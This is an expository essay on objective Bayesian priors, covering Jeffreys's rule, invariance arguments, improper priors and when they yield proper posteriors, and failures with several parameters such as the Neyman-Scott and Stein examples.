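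Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017), in *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood*, go further and question whether anyone can judge a prior apart from its model. Their main example is a 2007 paper by Satoshi Kanazawa, which used a survey of about 3,000 people to argue that beautiful parents have more daughters. The share of girls was 8 percentage points higher among the most attractive parents, with a standard error of 3.3. A flat prior on the difference gives a 99.2% probability that such parents are more likely to have girls. But the share of girls at birth is very stable across populations, and known differences between groups are around half a point or less. Under a prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the best estimate drops from 8 points to 0.007.

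A flat prior would have been harmless if the data had been precise enough to measure differences of this size, so whether it is a weak assumption depends on the experiment. The choice of scale hardly matters here. Gelman and colleagues note that a prior flat on the log-odds scale would give essentially the same answer, and the Jeffreys prior would too, because it is almost flat for probabilities near one half. Using an invariant rule does not make up for ignoring what people already know about births.

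Gelman and colleagues defend letting the prior depend on the model, but not Jeffreys's rule. They want priors that, combined with the model, would generate plausible data, and they distrust rules whose justification assumes large samples and strong signals. The claim in their title doesn't quite cover the stopping problem, since the investigator's two plans have the same likelihood up to a constant factor. A follow-up paper, announced in the blog post *Against Arianism 3* (2019), extends the claim from the likelihood to the experiment.

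### From invariance to ignorance

Bernardo's defence gives up the idea that drew many people to these priors, which is that they express ignorance. The argument for that idea starts from invariance:

1. Someone who is ignorant of a parameter is equally ignorant of every one-to-one function of it.
2. A prior that expresses this ignorance must therefore come from an invariant rule.
3. Jeffreys's rule is invariant.
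4. Its prior therefore expresses ignorance of the parameter.

The opening premise is hard to deny if it means only that hydrologists who don't know the flood rate don't know the mean wait either. Sometimes people take it to mean more, that an ignorant person's prior must have the same shape on both scales. The physicist E. T. Jaynes imagined two experimenters who measure the same unknown time in different units. He argued that because both are completely ignorant, they must use the same density function, and only a density proportional to one over the time allows this for every choice of units. The philosopher John Norton objects in *Ignorance and Indifference* (2008) that the two are not in the same state of knowledge. If one uses minutes and the other seconds, both know that the number of seconds will be sixty times the number of minutes.

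Norton accepts the argument only where two descriptions are perfectly symmetric. Suppose a glass holds wine and water, and the ratio of water to wine lies between 1/2 and 2. The ratio of wine to water then lies in the same range, so swapping the words "wine" and "water" leaves the description unchanged. By symmetry, the probability that there is more water than wine must be 50%, but a prior flat in the ratio of water to wine makes it 67%. Many priors satisfy the symmetry, including a density proportional to one over the ratio, and any density between 1 and 2 combined with its mirror image under the swap between 1/2 and 1.

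The argument for an invariant rule is weaker than it looks, because invariance is a property of rules, not of single priors. A hydrologist who adopts a flat prior on the rate and converts it to a prior on the waiting time contradicts herself only if she also insists that the prior on the waiting time be flat. Requiring invariance therefore excludes the rule "always use a flat prior" but no particular prior. The requirement also assumes that some probability distribution can express ignorance, which Norton denies.

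Jeffreys's rule certainly is invariant, but it stays invariant if its density is multiplied by any property of the sampling distribution itself, such as the entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the data are. For a single trial the entropy is

$$H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

which is highest at one half and falls to zero at 0 and 1. The Jeffreys prior gives a probability of 20% that $p$ is below 0.1. Multiplying by the entropy reduces this to 7%, and multiplying by $e^{-H(p)}$ raises it to 26%. The econometrician Arnold Zellner had a reason for using the factor $e^{-H(p)}$. According to Kass and Wasserman, his method looks for a prior that makes the data informative relative to the prior, and one version of it multiplies that factor by a power of the Jeffreys density. The result is invariant when the power is one.

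Hartigan (1964), in *Invariant Prior Distributions*, concluded that invariance arguments rarely determine a prior exactly. One of his own rules, which Kass and Wasserman reproduce, makes the point with floods. Write $\ell'$ and $\ell''$ for the slope of the log-likelihood and the derivative of that slope. The rule chooses the prior $h(\theta)$ for which

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\log h(\theta) = \frac{E[\ell'\,\ell'']}{I(\theta)}$$

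For one wait of $t$ years, $\ell'$ is $1/\lambda - t$ and $\ell''$ is $-1/\lambda^2$. Since $\ell''$ does not depend on the data and $\ell'$ averages zero, their product also averages zero, so $h$ is flat in the rate. Applied to the mean wait $\tau$, the same rule gives a prior proportional to $1/\tau^2$, which is what a flat prior on the rate becomes after conversion. Both this rule and Jeffreys's are invariant, but this one gives a 91% probability that the mean wait is under 10 years, while Jeffreys's gives 50%.

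Stricter kinds of invariance don't single out Jeffreys's rule either. Bernardo also requires that the answer stay the same if a sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps all the information the data contain about the parameter, replaces the data. George and McCulloch, in *On obtaining invariant prior distributions* (1993), build priors from measures of discrepancy between distributions and find that, within this family, only Jeffreys's is also invariant to relabelling the data. But Hartigan's rule passes both tests, because neither change affects the slope or curvature of the log-likelihood.

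The conclusion doesn't follow even if every premise is true. At best, the premises show that an ignorance prior must come from some invariant rule, not that every prior from an invariant rule expresses ignorance. Stopping rules also give a direct reason to reject the conclusion. Before the first trial, the investigator is equally ignorant of $p$ whichever plan she chooses. Suppose she rules out only values below one in a million. Jeffreys's rule then gives a 2% probability that $p$ is below one in a thousand if she fixes the number of trials, but 45% if she plans to stop at the third success, so the two priors can't both express her ignorance.

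### Ignorance without a probability

Norton argues that the search for an ignorance prior was bound to fail. He uses Keynes's example of a man who comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, though we have no idea which. If we consider the three countries equally likely, the probability that he comes from France is one third. If we instead group Ireland and Great Britain as the British Isles and consider the two options equally likely, that probability rises to one half.

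The usual response is to blame the principle of indifference, but Norton keeps the principle and drops the assumption that degrees of belief must be probabilities. In complete ignorance, he argues, we should have the same degree of belief in "Ireland", in "Great Britain" and in "Ireland or Great Britain", because we have no reason to favour any of them. Probabilities can't do this, because the probability of "Ireland or Great Britain" is the sum of the other two, so all three could be equal only if all were zero. France would then need a probability of one, which means certainty. Norton therefore proposes a single, non-numerical degree of belief for every proposition that might be true or false, and also for its negation. He thinks that a prior probability can represent partial ignorance at most, so he welcomes names such as "reference prior" that don't imply complete ignorance.

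This fits the failure of the four-step argument well, but it leaves the hydrologists unable to calculate, because Bayes's theorem needs numbers to start from. Benétreau-Dupin (2014), in *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much*, replies to Norton that Bayesians can represent ignorance by a set of probability functions. For example, if the hydrologists adopt all three flat priors at once, their probability that the mean wait is under 10 years is a range, from 9% to 91%. It narrows to between 12% and 74% after one wait of 10 years, and to between 45% and 53% after a hundred waits with that average.

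Forecasters report how little they know more honestly by giving the whole range of probabilities than by giving any single figure in it. However, they still have to decide which priors to include. If they represent complete ignorance by including every possible prior, they can't learn from the data. The range starts at 0% to 100%, and no finite record will ever narrow it, because some prior is always strong enough to outweigh the data.

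### Priors as conventions

Jeffreys came to rely less on the idea that there is one correct prior. In 1931 he wrote that a proposition has only one probability on given data, and that anyone who assigns a different one is wrong. Kass and Wasserman document that by 1955 he allowed that many methods might turn out to be equally good, in which case scientists could choose one by international agreement, as they do with units of measurement. When the subjectivist L. J. Savage remarked that nobody had defined "know nothing" precisely, Jeffreys answered, "but who needs a definition?"

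Kass and Wasserman report that most statisticians had moved to a similar view by 1996. They compare these priors to the default settings of a computer program, which people use when they lack the information to choose something better. On one version of this view, people who use the prior admit their ignorance, but the prior itself doesn't represent that ignorance.

A convention for choosing priors lets readers compare analyses by different people and makes it harder for an analyst to pick a prior that gives a favoured answer. The convention has to cover the stopping rule as well as the formula, or the investigator could still choose between 0.269 and 0.240 after seeing her results.

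However, changing the prior changes the probabilities, whereas changing units leaves a bridge the same length. The change in the probabilities is negligible when there is plenty of data, and Kass and Wasserman recommend Jeffreys's rule and its variants for that case. With small samples, they consider it dangerous to put faith in any default prior. They also admit that there is no simple test for whether a sample is large enough, and that the only completely reliable check is to repeat the analysis with a prior that includes what one knows.

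## Improper priors and when they yield a usable posterior

Many of the priors that Jeffreys's rule produces are improper. For the flood rate, the mass of the prior $1/\lambda$ between the rates $a$ and $b$ is

$$\int_a^b \frac{d\lambda}{\lambda} = \log\frac{b}{a}$$

Every tenfold range of rates therefore gets the same mass, about 2.3. There are infinitely many such ranges toward infinity and infinitely many toward zero, so the total mass is infinite. The constant prior for a location parameter has the same problem, because the line contains infinitely many intervals of length one and each gets the same mass. No constant factor can scale priors like these to a total of 1.

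With the mean wait limited to between 1 and 100 years, this prior gave a 50% probability that it is under 10. Without those limits, the mass is infinite both below and above 10 years, so that probability is undefined. Gradually widening the limits doesn't give a unique value either. If the mean wait lies between $10^{-a}$ and $10^{b}$ years, the probability that it is under 10 is $(a+1)/(a+b)$, which approaches one half if $a$ and $b$ grow at the same rate, and two thirds if $a$ grows twice as fast. An improper prior still gives the relative weights of two bounded intervals, but not the probability of either before any data.

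A single flood can be enough to turn this improper prior into a proper posterior. If the flood comes after 10 years, the likelihood is $\lambda e^{-10\lambda}$, and multiplying it by the prior $c/\lambda$, where $c$ is an arbitrary constant, gives $c\,e^{-10\lambda}$. The area under this curve is $c/10$, which is finite. Dividing by it removes $c$ and gives the posterior $10e^{-10\lambda}$. The probability that the mean wait is under 10 years is then 37%, compared with 41% when the hydrologists kept their limits.

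In general, an improper prior $p(\theta)$ yields a proper posterior from data $x$ if

$$\int f(x \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta < \infty$$

Berger and colleagues treat a proper posterior, one with a finite integral, as the minimal condition for using an improper prior. The prior $1/\lambda$ on a flood rate $\lambda$ fails this condition when hydrologists have watched for a fixed period and seen no flood, which matters for forecasts of events that have never happened.

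Even a proper posterior can lack a finite mean. After one flood, the posterior median of the mean wait is 14 years, but its posterior mean is infinite because very low flood rates, which imply enormous waits, still have too much probability. A second wait of 10 years brings the posterior mean down to 20 years. *Objective Bayesian inference for the Dhillon distribution* (2025) reports a similar problem in a two-parameter model. It proves that the Jeffreys prior gives a proper posterior when there are at least two observations and they are not all equal, but one parameter may still have no posterior mean.

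### Comparing models

The constant $c$ cancels when analysts estimate a rate within one model, but not when they compare models. Suppose an engineer says the flood rate is exactly 0.1 per year, while a colleague treats it as unknown, with prior $c/\lambda$. The usual Bayesian measure of the evidence between them is the Bayes factor, the ratio of the probabilities the two models assign to the data. For a wait of 10 years, the engineer's model gives a density of $0.1e^{-1} = 0.037$ and the colleague's gives $c/10$. The Bayes factor in the colleague's favour is therefore about $2.7c$, which can be any positive number because $c$ is arbitrary.

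Limits on the rate would fix $c$, but the Bayes factor would then depend on the limits. It is 0.53 with rates from 0.01 to 1 per year, and 0.10 with rates from one in a million to a million per year. The wider limits hardly change the colleague's posterior for the rate, but they shift the Bayes factor fivefold in favour of the engineer's model. *On the safe use of prior densities for Bayesian model selection* (Llorente, Martino and colleagues, 2022) shows the same effect for a flat prior over a growing range. The probability of the data under a model is the likelihood averaged over the prior. As the range grows, most of the parameter values in it fit the data badly, so the average falls towards zero. An extremely wide prior is therefore a strong assumption in a model comparison, even when it is harmless for estimation.

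The constant does cancel if both models contain the same improper parameter. Say there were 5 floods in the 50 years before a dam was built and 10 in the 50 years after. One model has a constant rate $\lambda$, and the other has a rate $\lambda$ that doubled when the dam went up. With the prior $c/\lambda$ in both, the Bayes factor in favour of doubling is

$$2^{10}\left(\frac{100}{150}\right)^{15} \approx 2.3$$

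When only one model has the parameter, analysts can use some of the data to make its prior proper. *Objective Bayes testing of Poisson versus inflated Poisson models* (2008) names two popular methods for this, the intrinsic and the fractional Bayes factor. The engineer's colleague could use the first wait of 10 years to turn $c/\lambda$ into the posterior $10e^{-10\lambda}$, then use that as the prior for a second wait. If the second wait is also 10 years, the Bayes factor is 0.68. It contains no arbitrary constant, but it comes from only half the data.

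### Posteriors as limits

Bayes's theorem applies to probability distributions, and an improper prior is not one, so using it in the formula needs a separate justification. *The Formal Definition of Reference Priors* (Berger, Bernardo and Sun, 2009) starts from how people use these priors in practice. Real parameters have bounds, but analysts often know only that the bounds are very wide. An improper prior is acceptable if it gives nearly the same answer as the same prior restricted to any sufficiently wide bounded range.

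To check this, cut the prior off outside a bounded range, scale what is left to a total of 1, and apply Bayes's theorem as usual. Then widen the range and repeat. Whenever the posterior from the uncut prior is proper, the posteriors from the cut-off priors approach it. The proof is short because the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two posteriors is simply

$$-\log(\text{share of the uncut posterior that lies inside the range})$$

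and this share approaches 1 as the range grows. After one flood at 10 years, the divergence is 0.10 if the rate lies between 0.01 and 1 per year, and 0.01 if it lies between 0.001 and 10.

### A limit that misleads

An example that Fraser, Monette and Ng published in 1985 shows that this argument does not justify every improper prior with a proper posterior. In the example, $\theta$ is an unknown positive whole number, and the observation $x$ is equally likely to be $2\theta$, $2\theta+1$, or $\theta/2$ rounded down (taken as 1 when $\theta = 1$). If $\theta$ is 5, then $x$ is 10, 11 or 2.

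If an observer sees $x = 2$, only $\theta = 1$, 4 or 5 could have produced it, and a flat prior over the whole numbers gives each a posterior probability of 1/3. For any $x$, the candidates are half of $x$ rounded down, $2x$ and $2x+1$, so the observer gives the pair $\{2x, 2x+1\}$ a probability of 2/3. But the pair contains the true value only if $x$ came from halving, which happens one time in three. The observer's 2/3 credible set therefore has coverage of 1/3 for every $\theta$ above 1, and never contains the true value when $\theta$ is 1.

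A proper prior can't do this, because coverage averaged over the prior always equals the average posterior probability.

Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié (2026), in *Inconsistency between Frequentist and Bayesian inference, approximation of improper priors*, explain what went wrong by writing the numbers in binary. Halving $\theta$ and rounding down deletes its last digit, while $2\theta$ and $2\theta+1$ append a 0 or a 1. There are twice as many numbers with eleven binary digits as with ten, so the total weight a flat prior gives to numbers of a given length doubles with each extra digit. The observer therefore expects $\theta$ to be longer than $x$ and believes that a digit was probably deleted, when a digit is more likely to have been added.

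If the observer instead cuts the flat prior off at some large number $N$, the posterior is the same as before for $x = 2$ and for every $x$ well below $N/2$. For each fixed $x$, the posterior therefore has a limit as $N$ grows, as the general proof requires. But for $x$ above $N/2$, both $2x$ and $2x+1$ lie beyond the cut-off, and the observer becomes certain of the remaining candidate. Under the cut-off prior, the probability of getting such an $x$ is one half, however large $N$ is.

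### Permissible priors

Berger, Bernardo and Sun therefore ask for agreement on average over the data. They call a prior permissible for a model if it meets two conditions:

- its posterior is proper for every possible data set;
- for some sequence of growing bounded ranges, the divergence between the cut-off posterior and the uncut one, averaged over the data that the cut-off prior predicts, goes to zero.

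The flat prior over whole numbers fails the second condition. The divergence is $\log 3$ in the affected half of the data sets and close to zero in the rest, so the average converges to $(\log 3)/2$, or about 0.55. (Berger and colleagues give the limit as $\log 3$, but the general formula in Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié also gives $(\log 3)/2$.) A prior proportional to $1/\theta$ meets the condition because it gives numbers of each binary length roughly the same total mass, so the lengths near the cut-off account for a shrinking share of the data as the range grows. Under this prior, the posterior probability of $\{2x, 2x+1\}$ falls to about one third, in line with its coverage.

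The prior $1/\lambda$ for a flood rate is also permissible, as are $1/\theta$ for almost any scale parameter and the flat prior for most location parameters. But convergence can be slow. For one flood, the average divergence is about 0.16 if the allowed rates span a factor of a million, and still about 0.08 if they span a factor of a trillion.

A flat prior can give credible sets with exactly the right coverage and still not be permissible. Berger and colleagues describe a location parameter for which this happens because the errors have such a heavy tail. They suggest that the analyst may then have to work out the parameter's true bounds after all.

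Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié prove that a permissible prior never has the fault of the flat prior over whole numbers, where the posterior probability of an event exceeds its sampling probability by at least a fixed margin, whatever the data and the true value. They also show that passing the test means less than its inventors hoped. The result can depend on the choice of bounded ranges, which Berger and colleagues suspected made no difference. A counterexample is a normal observation $x$ with mean $\theta$, a standard deviation of 1 and the prior $1+e^\theta$. Ranges from $-n$ to $n$ fail the test because the prior's mass concentrates near the upper end, where cutting off the range distorts the posterior. Ranges from $-e^{2n}$ to $n$ pass because the long negative stretch holds far more mass than the upper end. The prior therefore counts as permissible. But the posterior probability that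 $\theta$ lies above $x$ always exceeds 50% and rises towards 84% as $x$ grows, whereas in repeated sampling $\theta$ lies above $x$ exactly half the time.

In their later chapter on objective Bayesian inference, Berger and colleagues say that a proper posterior is enough to justify using the prior. This weaker standard would allow the flat prior over whole numbers, so the 2009 requirement is safer, though not a guarantee.

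### A variance that may be zero

In practice, improper priors more often fail the minimal condition. Suppose $m$ schools run a coaching programme for an exam, and a study estimates the effect in each school with a standard error of 1. The true effects vary between schools with standard deviation $\tau$. If $s^2$ is the sum of the squared deviations of the estimates from their average, the likelihood of $\tau^2$, after averaging over the other unknowns, is proportional to

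$$(1+\tau^2)^{-(m-1)/2}\exp\left\{-\frac{s^2}{2(1+\tau^2)}\right\}$$

Analysts commonly use the prior $1/\sigma^2$ for the variance $\sigma^2$ of ordinary measurements, so $1/\tau^2$ looks like the natural choice here. For ordinary measurements it works, because two different readings rule out a variance of zero. But estimates from different schools would differ through measurement error even if the programme had the same effect everywhere. At $\tau = 0$ the likelihood is $e^{-s^2/2}$, which is positive for any data. Close to zero, the posterior therefore behaves like a constant times $1/\tau^2$, and

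$$\int_0^{\varepsilon}\frac{d\tau^2}{\tau^2} = \infty$$

for every positive $\varepsilon$. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, draws the general lesson that a prior can't put infinite mass near a group variance of zero when the data can never exclude it.

Many analysts would respond by ruling out values of $\tau$ below some tiny number, which makes the prior finite near zero and the posterior proper. The table shows the posterior probability that $\tau$ is less than 0.1 (practically identical schools) for five schools with $s^2 = 5$.

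| Smallest $\tau$ allowed | Prior $1/\tau^2$ for the variance | Prior flat in $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 45% | 5% |
| 0.0001 | 71% | 5% |
| 0.000001 | 80% | 5% |
| 0.00000001 | 85% | 5% |

With the prior $1/\tau^2$, the analyst can get almost any answer above 45% by moving a cut-off that nobody would think to question. The cut-off makes almost no difference with a prior flat in $\tau$, which has little mass near zero. Gelman recommends the flat prior on $\tau$, as do Berger and colleagues, and it gives a proper posterior for three or more groups. With only three groups, Gelman found that it left too much probability on implausibly large values of $\tau$, and used a proper prior that falls off gradually above a chosen scale.

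This failure came from using a prior derived for a different problem, not from Jeffreys's rule itself. For the schools with a known average effect, the rule gives a prior for $\tau^2$ proportional to $1/(1+\tau^2)$, which is finite at zero.

### A cluster with no data

Jeffreys's rule fails in a mixture model that Berger and colleagues describe. Each observation is equally likely to come from a normal distribution with unknown mean $\theta$ or from one with mean 0, both with standard deviation 1. With probability $2^{-n}$, all $n$ observations come from the distribution with mean 0 and carry no information about $\theta$. The likelihood therefore stays above a fixed positive number however far $\theta$ is from the data, so under a flat prior the integral of likelihood times prior is infinite for every data set.

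The Jeffreys prior also gives an improper posterior. When $\theta$ is far from 0, about half of the observations come from the distribution centred at $\theta$, and each of these is as informative about $\theta$ as an ordinary normal observation. The Fisher information therefore levels off at one half instead of falling to zero, and the prior rises from 0.5 at $\theta = 0$ towards 0.71 far away. Berger and colleagues say that an improper posterior from the Jeffreys prior is very rare for one-parameter models, and that this model has no natural objective prior.

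Grazian and Robert (2017), in *Jeffreys priors for mixture estimation*, find that the Jeffreys prior gives an improper posterior when the weights, locations and scales of a mixture are all unknown, because a sample may contain no observations from one of the components. If only the weights are unknown, the Jeffreys prior is proper.

How much a cut-off matters in the mixture depends on the data. Suppose there is one observation, $x = 2$, and a flat prior on $\theta$ between $-B$ and $B$. The posterior probability that $\theta$ is more than 10 away from zero is 34% if $B$ is 20, 82% if $B$ is 100 and 98% if $B$ is 1,000. Now suppose there are ten observations, five at 0 and five at 6. It is so unlikely that all ten came from the distribution with mean 0 that distant values of $\theta$ would matter only if $B$ were around $10^{39}$ or more. The posterior without a cut-off is improper in both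 cases, but in the second any sensible cut-off gives the same answer.

### Why wide proper priors hide the failure

Instead of a sharp cut-off, many analysts use a very wide proper prior, which guarantees a proper posterior. For variances, a popular choice was the inverse-gamma distribution with both parameters set to 0.001, which appeared in examples for the statistics program BUGS. As these parameters approach zero, the prior approaches $1/\tau^2$, so it has the same defect. Gelman tried it on data from eight schools that ran coaching for the SAT, an American college entrance exam. The posterior for the variation between schools was sharply peaked near zero, as the prior was, whereas with a flat prior on the standard deviation, the data supported values up to about 20 points. Berger and colleagues warn that a prior of this type can leave the data with essentially no influence on the analysis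 while hiding that anything is wrong.

Software may not reveal that a posterior is improper. Programs usually draw a long chain of random samples from the posterior, which requires the likelihood times the prior but not its total. Tak, Ghosh and Ellis (2017), in *How proper are Bayesian models in the astronomical literature?*, reran a classic demonstration with measurements of $-10$ and $10$ from two groups and the prior $1/\sigma^2$ for the variance between groups. No proper posterior exists in this case, but 10,000 samples gave tidy, single-peaked histograms and passed the usual checks. The chain had started at a variance of 1 and never came near zero, where the infinite mass lies. If it had started close enough to zero, it would have stayed there.

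Tak and colleagues then looked at 75 papers with "Bayesian" in the title or abstract that two astronomy journals published in 2017. Fifty-two used proper priors, which guarantee a proper posterior. Three used improper priors without proving that the posterior was proper, and twenty did not specify their priors clearly enough for a reader to tell whether it was. Some of those 23 posteriors may well be proper, and even where one is not, the published estimates may be close to what a reasonable proper prior would give. But readers would have to do the mathematics themselves to find out.

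Only a proof that the integral is finite is a complete safeguard. Without one, an analyst can change the cut-off by a large factor and check whether the answer changes. If it does, the cut-off is acting as part of the prior and must be justified in the same way. An upper limit may be justifiable. In the SAT example, Gelman considers 100 points a realistic maximum for the standard deviation between schools. The prior $1/\tau^2$, however, needs a lower limit, and knowledge about schools does not help an analyst choose between 0.0001 and 0.000001.

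## What goes wrong with several unknown parameters

Most models have more than one unknown parameter. Jeffreys's rule extends to these models and stays invariant, but the joint prior it produces can lead to badly wrong answers about a single quantity, even when the posterior is proper and data are plentiful.

With parameters $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k$, the log-likelihood has a slope in each direction, and the Fisher information becomes a matrix. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the average product of two slopes:

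$$I_{ij}(\theta) = E\left[\frac{\partial \log f}{\partial\theta_i}\,\frac{\partial \log f}{\partial\theta_j}\right]$$

The diagonal entries measure how sharply the data distinguish values of one parameter when the others stay fixed. The other entries measure how far a change in one parameter can imitate a change in another. The rule combines them all through the determinant:

$$p(\theta) \;\propto\; \sqrt{\det I(\theta)}$$

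To check invariance, let $\varphi$ be new labels for the same distributions and let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives $\partial\varphi_i/\partial\theta_j$. The chain rule gives $I_\theta = J^{T} I_\varphi J$, so $\det I_\theta = (\det J)^2 \det I_\varphi$. Taking the square root leaves a factor of $|\det J|$, the factor by which the relabelling scales small volumes, so the rule gives the same prior under either labelling.

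### A mean and a spread

We take $n$ measurements from a normal distribution whose mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ are both unknown. One measurement carries Fisher information $1/\sigma^2$ about $\mu$ and $2/\sigma^2$ about $\sigma$, and the off-diagonal entries of the information matrix are zero. The determinant is $2/\sigma^4$, and the Jeffreys prior is proportional to its square root, which gives $1/\sigma^2$.

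It helps to work out the posterior for any prior of the form $\sigma^{-a}$. Write $\bar x$ for the average and $S$ for the sum of squared deviations from it. Multiplying prior by likelihood and integrating over $\sigma$ gives

$$p(\mu \mid x) \;\propto\; \left[S + n(\mu - \bar x)^2\right]^{-(n+a-1)/2}$$

This is Student's t distribution with $n+a-2$ degrees of freedom. It resembles a normal curve with heavier tails, and the tails get heavier as the degrees of freedom fall. Standard practice uses $n-1$, because estimating the mean uses up one measurement. The Jeffreys prior has $a=2$, which gives $n$ degrees of freedom.

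The difference is large in small samples. For two measurements, 9 and 11, the standard 95% interval for the mean runs from $-2.7$ to 22.7, while the Jeffreys prior gives 7.0 to 13.0. In repeated samples of two, the Jeffreys intervals contain the true mean only 80% of the time. This rises to 93.6% with ten measurements and 94.9% with a hundred.

The prior favours small $\sigma$ because the rule gives equal mass to equally distinguishable steps. A shift in the mean becomes detectable when it reaches some fraction of $\sigma$, so if $\sigma$ halves, the same range of means contains twice as many steps. Each unknown mean therefore multiplies the prior by an extra factor of $1/\sigma$.

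Jeffreys objected to that accumulation. With $k$ groups that have different means and a common $\sigma$, his rule gives $\sigma^{-(k+1)}$, and the degrees of freedom equal the total number of observations, however many means there are. Kass and Wasserman explain that he found this unacceptable because, with 30 observations and a given pooled variance, an analyst would be no less certain of one group's mean when estimating ten means than when estimating only one.

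A problem that Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott posed in 1948 is an extreme case of this. Suppose a laboratory measures 1,000 samples twice each with an instrument whose true error variance is 1. Each sample has its own unknown mean, so only the difference between its two readings gives information about the error. The squared deviations within pairs should add up to about 1,000. Under the Jeffreys prior, the posterior mean of the variance is that sum divided by 1,998, or about 0.50, with a posterior standard deviation of 0.016. Measuring more samples narrows the posterior further around half the true value.

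Jeffreys's remedy was to treat location parameters separately from the rest. His rule gives a flat prior for $\mu$ when $\sigma$ is held fixed, and a prior of $1/\sigma$ for $\sigma$ when $\mu$ is held fixed. Their product is $1/\sigma$, which statisticians now call the Jeffreys independence prior. It restores $n-1$ degrees of freedom, and in the laboratory it puts the error variance at about 1.00.

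But treating parameters separately loses the invariance that motivated the rule. Suppose we describe the same normal distribution by its signal-to-noise ratio $\delta = \mu/\sigma$ and $\sigma$. Applying the rule to each parameter with the other held fixed gives a flat prior for $\delta$ and a prior proportional to $1/\sigma$ for $\sigma$. Converted back to $\mu$ and $\sigma$, their product is proportional to $1/\sigma^2$, the prior Jeffreys had rejected.

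### Left and right Haar priors

We can also derive both of these priors from symmetry. A measurement can be written as $x = \mu + \sigma z$, where $z$ is a standardized error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The pair $(\mu, \sigma)$ turns $z$ into $x$ by stretching it by $\sigma$ and then shifting it by $\mu$. We can apply a further stretch and shift either before this step, to $z$, or after it, to $x$.

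Suppose each reading equals $\mu$ plus $\sigma$ times a standardized error. An analyst can shift and rescale the readings, as when converting them from Celsius to Fahrenheit. The left Haar prior, named after the mathematician Alfréd Haar, gives every region of parameter values the same mass before and after such a change. The analyst can also standardize the error differently, so that the parameters become, say, the upper quartile and the interquartile range. The right Haar prior keeps the mass of every region the same under this second kind of change. Here the left Haar prior is $1/\sigma^2$, which is also the prior Jeffreys's rule gives, and the right Haar prior is $1/\sigma$.

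Symmetry doesn't really settle which prior to use, because either kind of change only multiplies a density $\sigma^{-a}$ by a constant, whatever $a$ is, and constants cancel in the posterior. Coverage is a stronger argument for the right Haar prior. Berger and colleagues report that its credible sets have exactly the stated coverage in models of this type, even for combinations such as $\mu + \sigma$.

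The right Haar prior can depend on how people record the data, though. Kass and Wasserman give an example from Peter McCullagh that uses the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. If $x$ has a Cauchy distribution, so does $1/x$. An analyst who records $x$ gets the right Haar prior $1/\sigma$. A colleague who records $1/x$ and converts the result gets

$$\frac{1}{\sigma(\mu^2+\sigma^2)}$$

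Jeffreys's rule would have given both of them $1/\sigma^2$. That prior avoids the other prior's problem with reciprocals, described earlier, but has worse coverage.

A model with two correlated normal variables has more than one right-Haar prior. Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2015) describe two in *Overall Objective Priors*. One works well for the first variable's mean and standard deviation but not for the second's, and the other does the reverse. Averaging the two densities gives a worse prior than either. The square root of their product works better, and they recommend it for general use in this model.

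### A thousand categories and three observations

Impropriety is not to blame for all of this, because the rule can also fail when its prior is proper. Berger and colleagues consider observations that fall into one of 1,000 categories with unknown probabilities $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_{1000}$. One could think of a naturalist identifying birds in a region with 1,000 possible species. The rule gives

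$$p(\theta) \;\propto\; \prod_{i=1}^{1000}\theta_i^{-1/2}$$

which acts like half an observation in every category. With two categories this is the Jeffreys prior for a success probability, and half an observation on each side does little harm.

Now suppose the naturalist sees three birds, two of one species and one of another. The posterior mean for a species seen $x_i$ times is

$$\frac{x_i + \tfrac12}{3 + 500}$$

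The two species she has seen get $2.5/503$ and $1.5/503$, a total of 0.8%. The other 998 species share the remaining 99.2%, because the prior adds 500 imaginary observations to her three real ones. A flat prior does worse, since it adds a whole observation to each category and leaves the two species with 0.5%.

Three birds are weak evidence, but that doesn't justify the 0.8%, because the prior makes a strong assumption about how common a species can be. Before any bird is seen, it gives a probability below one in $10^{20}$ that any species makes up more than a tenth of the population. A person who knew nothing about the region would have no reason to rule that out.

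The answer also depends on how finely the naturalist divides the species she isn't asking about. If she groups them all as "others", the rule gives the species she saw twice a posterior mean of $2.5/4$, or 62.5%. If she lists all 1,000 species, its posterior mean after the same three sightings is 0.5%. Keynes's example of the man from France, Ireland or Great Britain had the same defect. The rule's invariance doesn't prevent this, because it only covers one-to-one changes of parameters, and merging categories discards parameters.

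### A hundred means and the sum of their squares

Charles Stein published an example in 1959 in which the prior looks harmless. There are 100 unknown means $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_{100}$ and one measurement $x_i$ of each, with a normal error of standard deviation 1. The information matrix is the identity, so its determinant is constant and the Jeffreys prior is flat. Each mean then has a normal posterior centred on its measurement with standard deviation 1. Each posterior is sensible, and its intervals have exactly the right coverage.

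The trouble appears if the investigator asks about the total $T = \sum\mu_i^2$, which might represent the energy in a signal. Say its true value is 100. Each measurement is a mean plus an error, so on average $x_i^2$ exceeds $\mu_i^2$ by the error variance, which is 1. The squared measurements therefore add up to about 200. In the posterior, $\mu_i$ is in turn uncertain around $x_i$ with variance 1, so the expected value of $\mu_i^2$ is $x_i^2 + 1$. That adds another 100:

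$$E[T \mid x] = \sum x_i^2 + 100 \approx 300$$

The analysis thus adds the noise a second time when it should subtract it. A simple unbiased estimate is $\sum x_i^2 - 100$, which comes to about 100.

When the squared measurements add up to 200, the posterior standard deviation of $T$ is only about 32, and the posterior probability that $T$ is 100 or less is under one in $10^{15}$. Measuring more means doesn't help. With 10,000 means whose squares average 1, the posterior for that average centres on 3, with a standard deviation of about 0.03. Kass and Wasserman report Stein's result that the coverage of a one-sided credible interval for $T$ tends to zero as the number of means grows.

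A flat prior over the means implies a prior for $T$ that no one would choose if asked about $T$ directly. $T$ determines the distance of the point $(\mu_1, \dots, \mu_{100})$ from the origin, and in 100 dimensions the volume at a given distance grows very rapidly with that distance. The implied prior density for $T$ is therefore proportional to $T^{49}$, which makes it more than $10^{23}$ times as high at $T = 300$ as at $T = 100$.

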